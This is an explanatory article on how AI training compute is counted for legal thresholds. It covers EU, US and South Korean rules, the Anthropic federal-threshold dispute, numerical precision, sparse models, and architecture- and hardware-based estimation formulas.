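# Common rules for counting the compute used to train AI models

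## Training compute and the laws that count it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and South Korea have used it to identify models whose developers have extra duties, such as running safety tests or notifying a regulator. They set thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26.

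Regulators, developers and researchers each follow their own convention for counting training compute, meaning a written rule about which operations count, how much each one counts and how to estimate the total. The same model can therefore exceed a compute threshold under one convention but not under another. One proposal would have rival states, above all the United States and China, write a single convention together, on the theory that cooperating on measurement is safer than cooperating on most of AI policy.

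### What happens during training

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Large language models have billions of parameters or more. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. In the forward pass, the computer combines the tokens with the parameters to make a prediction, usually of the next token. It then compares the prediction with the actual next token and calculates the error, called the loss. The backward pass goes through the network in reverse to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The computer then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss and repeats the process with more text. A large model is trained on trillions of tokens this way.

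Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies a typical parameter by one incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The numbers are mostly in floating point, the computer's version of scientific notation, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Some chips can do part of the work in whole numbers, which is why American laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations".

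FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the speed of a chip in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would be the car's speed. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the first American rule of this kind, set one threshold for the total compute used to train a model and another for the speed of a computing cluster. The second threshold applied whether or not the owner ever trained anything on the cluster.

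Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns from a huge and varied dataset. Post-training then refines the model through fine-tuning on narrower data and through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. These estimates predate the heavy spending on reinforcement learning that began soon afterwards.

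A single chip helps show how large the thresholds are. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, which can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, one A100 would need about ten years to reach 10^23 FLOP, a thousand years to reach 10^25 and ten thousand years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand A100s working together would reach 10^25 in a little over five weeks, but would take rather longer in practice because no real training run keeps its chips at peak speed.

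### Why lawmakers chose this number

A regulator who wants to examine dangerous models before their public release can ask for an estimate of training compute before training starts. Developers can give one that early because they have to plan the size of a large run to book the chips for it. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and the number of users isn't known until people start using it. Heim and Koessler add that an outsider can check the compute figure, because the company that rents out the chips has its own record of how many ran and for how long.

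Training runs that use more compute also tend to cost more. A university laboratory or a small company cannot afford a run of 10^26 operations, so a threshold that high excludes them without a list of exemptions.

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, which are curves of loss against compute that researchers have fitted to training runs of many sizes. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, provided the developer increases the parameters and the data in the right proportion, so the loss of a large run can be predicted from a series of small ones. Lower loss tends to go with more ability at real tasks, but this relation is less regular. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Early versions could do almost no arithmetic, and the skill seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though some researchers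 attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The last step, from ability to potential harm, is less certain still. The argument is that a more able model is more useful to a criminal and that more people will rely on it.

Supporters of thresholds accept this. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, then choose safety measures based on closer tests of those models. Even a first filter needs updating, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute required for a given ability.

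Heim and Koessler also note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, but suggest that the details of the method hardly matter because the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold every year, doubling every six months. If two conventions disagree by a factor of two, which is a small disagreement in this subject, a developer growing at that pace reaches a compute threshold six months sooner under one than under the other. That is tolerable for a rough filter, but less so for a company whose model is just under 10^25 by its own count and just over by the regulator's, because EU law gives it two weeks to notify the authorities once it meets the threshold.

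### The thresholds and their status

The EU uses two compute figures. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 to help developers work out whether a model counts as "general-purpose". The Commission associates that amount of compute with a model of about one billion parameters trained on a large dataset, but it accepts that some models above the figure are not general-purpose and some below it are.

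In the United States, the usual threshold is 10^26 operations. It first appeared in Executive Order 14110 and then in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 1047 also required a training cost above $100 million and set a separate threshold of at least 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning such a model. California's second attempt, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost test. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how closely the amended version follows California's law.

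| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 floating-point operations, counted cumulatively: presumption of systemic risk | Duties apply since 2 August 2025, with fines available from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 floating-point operations, in a model that can generate language, or images or video from text: indication of a general-purpose model | Current, but not legally binding |
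| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | California's definition | Law since 27 March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Matches California's threshold | Passed in 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and its decree | 10^26 floating-point operations, counted cumulatively; the figure is in the decree | In force since 22 January 2026 |
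| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion rule | 10^26 operations: licence needed to export the parameters of an unpublished model | The Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Matches California's threshold | Discussion draft in the House of Representatives |
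| Anthropic's federal framework | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus a test of revenue or spending | Company proposal of June 2026 |

Two rules with the same exponent can count different things. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The preamble to the EU's AI Act covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, including the generation of synthetic data, which is training data produced by another model. The EU total can therefore include work done before the training run began, which Orrick's summary of the California law doesn't mention.

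The choice of 10^26 was never very scientific. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that no model on the market had reached that threshold when the executive order came out in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. The think tank cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It would prefer that Congress order a definition based on capability. The White House has already taken that approach in the voluntary framework it completed in August 2026. The Center for American Progress describes the framework as covering models that match or exceed today's most advanced, and its description mentions no amount of compute.

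China is not in the table and does not appear to have a binding threshold for training compute. Its main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, applies to services offered to the public in China, regardless of the size of the training run. Heim and Koessler found that an early draft of a Chinese AI law included training compute as one of several criteria for "critical AI", but scholars wrote that draft and it was not binding. In talks on a joint standard, Chinese negotiators would therefore have no domestic figure to defend, but no Chinese regulator would need the compute count either.

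### The dispute over a federal threshold

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wants a federal compute threshold ten times lower than the one states have set. Amodei, its chief executive, has written that the company helped to pass the laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which use 10^26. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for binding federal rules that would apply at "more than 10^25 training FLOP". The rules would cover only developers that also have over $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually.

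Anthropic then circulated a draft bill in Congress, and it leaked in October. Safety advocates thought it would make a dangerous model harder to block, and the company promised to rewrite a passage on overriding state law (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the threshold, writing in a post that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

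David Sacks returned to the point on 30 November, the day Amodei published another letter asking for federal rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the letter as the latest of several such appeals. Leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, roughly 100 times the proposed threshold of 10^25. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the objection is that such a low threshold protects incumbents, including Anthropic, because rich laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones.

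The arithmetic is right. At fourfold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years, so 10^25 describes the leading models of roughly 2023. The claim about small firms is weaker, at least as an objection to the June framework. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would stay outside that framework even if it trained a model at 10^26. The strength of the objection to the October draft depends on whether that draft kept the second condition.

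The choice of counting method matters for developers whose training compute is near a legal threshold. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, those are the mid-sized firms on whose behalf Sacks objects. The choice makes no difference to the companies that use the most compute, because no plausible method would reduce a count of 10^27 FLOP to 10^25.

Congress has adopted neither figure. The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 whose duties vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an updated version in November (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

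### Who has written rules for the count

Most of the detailed thinking about how to count is in four documents, none of which is a binding standard or comes from a Chinese institution. The earliest, *Measuring Training Compute* (2024), is a short brief in which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends principles for how model developers can measure training compute. Heim and Koessler endorse it, though the Forum represents the companies that the thresholds cover. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 carry the most legal weight because the Commission will base its enforcement on them, although only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A 2025 study by outside researchers for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has the status of technical advice. *Practical Principles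 for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), an academic proposal by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, has no official status and aims mainly to stop developers from using loopholes in the count.

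## The operation and its numerical precision

Nearly all training arithmetic consists of multiply-and-add steps, D = A × B + C, which modern chips perform as a single instruction called a fused multiply-add. The AI industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, rather than as one instruction. The US Bureau of Industry and Security wrote this convention into *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), on the ground that chip makers' data sheets already use it. Counting each step as one operation would halve every total, so a model at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would drop to 0.8 × 10^25, below the EU's threshold.

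Article 3(67) of the EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a value, so a literal reader could add to the count each time the chip saves a result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) avoid this in practice, because their formula for ordinary language models counts only multiplications and additions. It allows six of these operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

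The Act's definition also omits integer operations, which American laws include. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) mentions two methods, SwitchBack and JetFire, for training with 8-bit integers. On a literal reading, a developer who did all the arithmetic with integers would have used no floating-point operations. A court would probably not accept that, but a common standard could prevent the problem by treating floating-point and integer operations alike, as the Frontier Model Forum does.

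### Sparse models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Part of its network consists of sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. Agrusa and colleagues trained this design on a trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, counting all the parameters gives 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP for that run, above the Commission's 10^23 figure for general-purpose models. Counting only the active parameters gives 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, well below it.

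The active parameters are the right ones to count, because the chip does no arithmetic with the others. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, recommends counting only active parameters. The Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A developer who applied it to Nemotron 3 Nano would overcount the compute tenfold.

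Sparsity can also be much finer. Some Nvidia chips support a pattern in which two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, and they skip the multiplications by zero. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on non-zero parameters. However, chip makers often advertise a "sparse" peak speed that is double the dense one, because they count the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them. An estimate that uses this speed therefore includes those multiplications in the total. The American export rule avoids this problem by using only dense speeds.

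### Number formats and why developers shrank them

A floating-point number uses one bit for the sign, some for the exponent, which sets the rough size, and the rest for the digits. A 32-bit number carries about seven decimal digits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format in AI, covers the same range of sizes with only two or three digits. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Numbers this coarse are usable because every block of 16 shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which raises the storage to about 4.5 bits per number.

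Developers accept the rounding because each halving of the bits roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. Shorter numbers also take less memory and move between chips faster. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, 8-bit training saves about 16 gigabytes of memory per chip, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

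In practice, every low-precision training run mixes number formats. The chip multiplies short numbers but usually keeps the running sum in 32 bits, and developers leave the parts of the network most sensitive to rounding in a longer format. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a 4-bit recipe that keeps the last 15% of the network in higher precision, along with the attention layers, which relate each token to the others. One type of layer stayed in 8-bit because rounding to 4-bit turned up to 40% of its values into zero.

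AI training has moved quickly to shorter number formats. *MOSS* (2025) reports that most training software still used 16-bit by default, with 8-bit as the next step once Nvidia's Hopper chips supported it. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) credits DeepSeek-V3 with the first successful 8-bit run of its kind at that scale. Ling-1T, another large Chinese model, also used 8-bit for much of its arithmetic. *Delta-Matching* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 used 4-bit for some of its parameters during post-training. Nvidia trained the two larger Nemotron 3 models, Super and Ultra, in 4-bit.

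Much less is public about closed models. Among the developers of reasoning models that Erben and colleagues looked at, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training. Even for open models, the download format doesn't reliably show the precision used in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) offers its models in 8-bit and 4-bit versions and compares their scores with those of 16-bit versions. Converting the largest finished model to 4-bit lowers its score by 0.6 points on average, but this doesn't show how its developers trained it.

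### The rule that every operation counts the same

The Frontier Model Forum, the Commission, and Erben and colleagues all say to ignore numerical precision when counting operations. In paragraph 125 of its guidelines, the Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision".

The Forum reasons that the number of operations is the main driver of capability, though it grants that the workload on the chip may differ. Erben and colleagues write that if two models are trained with the same number of operations, one in 32-bit and one in 16-bit, the 32-bit model is only marginally better. This is a good argument for ignoring the difference between 32 and 16 bits, but a weaker one for ignoring precision in 4-bit training, which stores each number much less precisely.

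Equal counting is also convenient, because an architecture-based estimate can then be calculated from parameters and tokens without knowing the number format. A hardware-based estimate does require the format, because it starts from the chip's peak speed, which depends on the format. In the Commission's worked example, "Model H" took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission assumes the chips achieved half their 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s), which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer had trained in 8-bit with the same utilisation, the same chip-hours would have given about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

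### How American export controls weigh precision

United States export controls use the opposite rule for chips. They rate a chip by its "total processing performance", which is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The calculation uses the longer bit length if the two inputs to a multiplication differ, and the highest result if the chip supports several formats. One of the control levels is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security still required exporters to state a chip's total processing performance on licence applications.

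The weighting keeps a chip from looking more powerful just because it handles shorter numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that short numbers had inflated the results of an earlier American formula in this way.

The two rules give different results when a training run on the H100 switches from 16-bit to 8-bit operations. The chip performs 989 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit and 1,979 in 8-bit. Multiplying each speed by its bit length gives 15,824 and 15,832, which differ only because of rounding. Under equal counting, however, the switch doubles the number of operations added to the model's total each hour. The table extends the calculation to two newer Nvidia chips, using the dense peak speeds that Tang and colleagues list. The speeds for Rubin are preliminary.

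| Chip and format | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Total processing performance | Operations in an hour at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 15,824 | 3.6 × 10^18 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 | 7.1 × 10^18 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,200 | 35,200 | 7.9 × 10^18 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 | 36,000 | 1.6 × 10^19 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9,000 | 36,000 | 3.2 × 10^19 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | 64,000 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
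| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,500 | 140,000 | 6.3 × 10^19 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35,000 | 140,000 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

Even the export metric stops being neutral on Nvidia's Rubin chip, because the chip has far more 8-bit and 4-bit capacity than its 16-bit speed would suggest. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 4-bit on Rubin could do almost nine times as many operations an hour. Real runs gain less than the peak speeds imply. On Hopper chips, 8-bit matrix multiplication in Nvidia's software is about 1.7 times as fast as 16-bit, and the parts of the run left in higher precision don't speed up.

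No threshold now in force weights training operations in proportion to their bit width. If one did, with 16-bit as the baseline, a training run of 10^25 4-bit operations would count as 2.5 × 10^24.

### Does a 4-bit operation teach as much?

Counting operations equally at every precision assumes that a training run of 10^25 operations in 4-bit produces about as capable a model as a run of 10^25 operations in 16-bit. Nobody has published that comparison, which would mean paying for two runs of that size, but there are smaller experiments.

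The largest tests of 4-bit training come from Nvidia, which sells the chips and has an interest in the results. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model in 4-bit on 10 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Its loss and test scores stayed close to those of a model trained in 8-bit. For Nemotron 3, Nvidia compared 4-bit with 16-bit. The 4-bit loss was less than 1% higher for a model with 3 billion active parameters and less than 0.6% higher for one with 8 billion, and the larger model's test scores were comparable in both formats. Agrusa and colleagues found loss gaps of under 1.2% for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and under 0.81% for Nemotron 3 Nano, after training each on a trillion tokens.

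A gap of 1% sounds negligible, but loss falls so slowly with compute that a small difference in loss can stand for a large difference in compute. The best tool for converting one into the other is a scaling law by Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*. They ran 375 combinations of model size, data and format, with models of 280 to 910 million parameters and 12.8 to 35.8 billion tokens. They used 16-, 8- and 4-bit formats separately in the forward and backward passes, then fitted this formula to the loss L:

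L = (A(ρ_N N)^−α + B(ρ_D D)^−β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the 16-bit runs. The other terms describe the effects of rounding. ρ_N reduces the model to its effective size, which is about 92% of its parameters in 4-bit and 98% in 8-bit. ρ_D would do the same for the data, but it came out at almost exactly 1. ε_f and ε_b are penalties from the forward and backward passes that don't depend on the size of the model or dataset. With the best 4-bit methods, they add up to about 0.023.

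Because the penalties are fixed, the error from counting 4-bit and 16-bit operations equally depends on scale. The largest runs in the experiment used about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP. At that size, the fitted formula predicts that a 4-bit run matches a 16-bit run that used about a quarter fewer operations, so the error is modest. At 10^25 FLOP, the same formula predicts that a 4-bit run matches a 16-bit run of only about 10^24. At that scale, more training can lower the loss by only about 0.03, so offsetting a penalty of 0.023 takes a great deal of compute.

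That tenfold discount is an extrapolation over almost five orders of magnitude. It also assumes 4-bit arithmetic in every block of the network, which Nvidia avoids. Nvidia's results still don't refute it, because at 10^25 the formula predicts a total loss about 0.9% higher in 4-bit, similar to the gap Nvidia reports and calls small. The better evidence against a large discount is that Nvidia's gap shrank as the model grew and that the test scores hardly changed.

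Kim and colleagues conclude from the fixed penalties that the best precision rises with the compute budget. If 4-bit arithmetic runs three times as fast as 16-bit, 8-bit becomes the better choice under their law for the forward pass from about 10^20 FLOP and for both passes from about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Earlier scaling laws had predicted that the best precision doesn't depend on the budget. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run used far more compute than either threshold, so either Nvidia gave up some quality for speed or the law overstates the penalty for large models.

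Low precision can also make training fail outright, and small tests may not reveal the problem. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model in 4-bit, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Tang and colleagues trained models with 8-bit attention and found a modest loss gap from the 16-bit version at 569 million parameters. At 1.67 billion, the validation loss was 1.90, against 1.42 for 16-bit. Rounding had invalidated a shortcut in the backward pass, and correcting this brought the loss back to 1.42. The faulty and corrected models had almost the same operation count, so the count is informative only if the developer got the numerics right.

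Equal counting errs in a known direction, which is useful for a legal threshold. It overstates low-precision runs, so the threshold catches some models that are weaker than their totals suggest. Weighting by bits would cut a 4-bit run to a quarter of its count, which is far too large a cut at the scale Kim and colleagues tested and possibly too small a cut at 10^25 operations. Equal counting is the better default until someone publishes larger comparisons. Developers could easily report the format used in each stage alongside the total, and a regulator could then apply a discount later without asking for a new count.

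The choice affects the United States and China differently, though. Fast 4-bit arithmetic needs Nvidia's Blackwell chips or later, or equivalent chips. If every operation counts equally, a developer with those chips reports a higher total for the same number of chip-hours than a rival limited to older ones. Weighting operations by bits would hide much of that difference.

### Chinese statistics and unfamiliar chips

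China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes national computing capacity in exaFLOP/s, or 10^18 operations a second. These figures measure the speed of installed machines, not the compute used to train any model. The national totals have generally been at 32-bit precision, which suits a mix of ordinary servers, supercomputers and AI chips. More recent figures for AI computing alone have been at 16-bit. Nvidia's A100 does 312 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit but only 19.5 in standard 32-bit, so the same machines can have sixteen times as much capacity in the 16-bit figures as in the 32-bit ones. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for V3, which matches neither series.

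The number of formats is also growing. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support two 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, and *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) concerns another, which uses block scaling in a format called UE5M3. Two "4-bit" runs may therefore lose different amounts of precision to rounding.

Some newer chips, as their makers describe them, don't work in ordinary multiply-add steps. FuriosaAI builds its chip around tensor contractions, which combine whole arrays of numbers at once, and Etched hard-wires the operations of one type of network into the silicon. An "operation" on one company's data sheet may therefore not match an operation on another's. Counting the model's arithmetic instead of the chip's avoids most of this problem, because a given network needs the same multiplications and additions on any hardware.

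Counting all operations equally doesn't help when the network itself changes. BitNet models restrict their parameters to one bit, so additions can replace most of the multiplications. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations such a model actually performs, and suggest that the usual six per parameter per token might fall to 0.16. But they derive 0.16 from energy use, which is 7.66 picojoules for an ordinary multiplication and addition and 0.20 for BitNet's. Equal counting is supposed to rule out weighting operations by energy. Removing the multiplications and keeping the additions would leave about three operations per parameter per token. A run that the ordinary formula puts at 10^25 FLOP would come to 5 × 10^24 by that count and to less than 3 × 10^23 by the energy-based one.

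## Two ways to estimate the total

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's architecture, using parameters and tokens, or from the hardware, using the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast they ran. The European Commission accepts both methods in its guidelines, although they appear to give estimates that differ by a factor of ten for one of the Commission's examples.

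### Counting from the architecture

The standard formula is C ≈ 6PD, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. It comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). The six is the number of operations the chip does for each parameter each time the model processes a token:

1. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations.
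2. In the backward pass, the chip works out how a change in the parameter would affect the loss. It multiplies the same incoming number by an error signal from the next layer and adds the result to another sum, which takes two more.
3. The chip also passes the error signal back to the previous layer. To do so it multiplies the signal by the parameter and adds again, for the last two.

Adjusting the parameter takes a few more operations, but developers usually do this once per large batch of tokens, so Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* ignores that step.

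The Commission's "Model A" has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the Commission's 10^23 figure for general-purpose models. "Model C" has less than a sixth as many parameters, but its training used 36 trillion tokens, so its total is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

D counts a token each time the model trains on it. The dataset for "Model G" had only 61 billion tokens, but the developer went through it 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. The model has 2.6 billion parameters, so the total is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the dataset's size as D would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

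Sources differ on which parameters to count in P. A language model begins by looking up each token in a table of parameters called the embedding, which involves no multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding out of P, while the Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the input table but includes the output layer, which does involve multiplication. The choice hardly matters for a very large model, but *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that ignoring embeddings can bias the estimate for small ones.

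### Where six per parameter fails

The formula assumes that every token uses every parameter exactly once and that training can change all of them. Mixture-of-experts models break the first assumption because each token uses only some of their parameters, so P should include only the active ones. Even then, an unusual design can make the count wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Nvidia that trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. The model shrank each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. The training software counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048, and so reported about three times too many.

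Frozen parameters are ones that the developer leaves unchanged during training, for example when adding image input to a finished language model. The chip skips step 2 for these, so they take four operations per token. Erben and colleagues give the formula (2 × trainable parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D. If a developer freezes 9 billion of a model's 10 billion parameters and trains on a trillion tokens, the formula gives 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^22. This is still too high if the frozen layers all come before the trainable ones. In that case nothing earlier in the network needs the error signal, so the chip also skips step 3 for the frozen layers and the total is 2.4 × 10^22. The formula also calls the trainable parameters "active", which could cause confusion in a standard because the study uses the same word for the experts that process a given token.

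6PD leaves out some of the work in attention layers, which compare each token with the earlier ones using multiplications that don't involve parameters. This work grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025) derives the extra cost as 6SWn operations per token, where S is the length of the text in tokens, W is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) and n is the number of layers. In a model of standard proportions, this raises the 6PD total by a fraction S/(12W). For a model 4,096 numbers wide, the increase is 17% with texts of 8,192 tokens and 267% with texts of 131,072.

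Papers also count the attention term in two ways. A token attends only to earlier tokens, so half of the possible comparisons are unnecessary, and *CWM* leaves them out. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a formula from Google's PaLM model that includes them, which doubles the term.

Developers have mostly trained on shorter texts, so the error has been small. About 5% of the training for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used texts of 131,000 tokens, and most of the rest used texts of about 8,000. Erben and colleagues put the model's total at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count. The *Beam* report puts attention at about 2% of its pre-training total.

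The Commission tries to exclude cases where the formula works poorly by restricting it to "large" models, but its definition of "large" is mistaken. A footnote says that the number of parameters should be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, compare that twelfth with the model's width, not its number of parameters. For a context of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000. Any modern language model has more parameters than that, so the test excludes none of them.

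Image networks cause a different problem, because many of them slide the same small filter across the whole picture and use each parameter thousands of times. In one of Epoch AI's examples, 16 filters have a total of 2,000 parameters, and the network applies them at 40,000 positions on each image. A forward pass therefore takes 2 × 2,000 × 40,000, or 1.6 × 10^8, operations, but counting two operations per parameter would give 4,000.

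Epoch AI's answer for that example is about 10^12, which overstates the layer's compute by a factor of 6,400 because the calculation uses the area of the image instead of the area of the filter. The table in the same guide has the correct formula, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the method for its current database, has the incorrect one. It is unclear whether this has affected actual entries, but a common standard would have to catch this kind of error.

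### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based formula is C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved.

The Commission uses this method for "Model B", an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 hours on A100 chips. The calculation is 200,000 × 3,600 seconds × 300 trillion FLOP/s × 50%, which gives about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23. The peak speed is approximately the figure in Nvidia's data sheet, but the 50% utilization is an assumption. If utilization were below 46%, the estimate for Model B would fall below 10^23 FLOP.

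Utilisation is the hardest term to estimate because it varies widely and few developers publish it. Chips spend time waiting for data from their memory or from other chips, and some steps can't start until others finish. Chips also slow down to limit heat and power use. The H100's official peak assumes a clock speed of 1,830 MHz, but when Pedersen and colleagues ran one large multiplication continuously, the clock averaged 1,352 MHz. A chip that never waited would have reached only 74% of its official peak at that speed.

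Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. Measured values are often lower than the Commission's 50%. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 25% across 608 jobs at one commercial cluster, where the largest job used 5,888 chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% while training ran steadily and 18% with slow restarts included. When Epoch AI studied what drives the growth of training compute, only 22 models in its sample had a utilisation estimate. At 25% utilisation, Model B's total would be 5.4 × 10^22.

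The Frontier Model Forum avoids the difficulty by leaving out utilisation. In its brief, the hardware method multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak operations, which gives an upper limit. The Forum suggests this method mainly for initial assessments. For Model B, this limit would be twice the Commission's figure.

The Commission asks for "GPU utilisation", which could be misread because in ordinary monitoring software it can mean how busy the chip is. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this figure can stay high while the chip waits for memory and does little arithmetic. A developer who entered 95% from a dashboard could overstate the total several times over.

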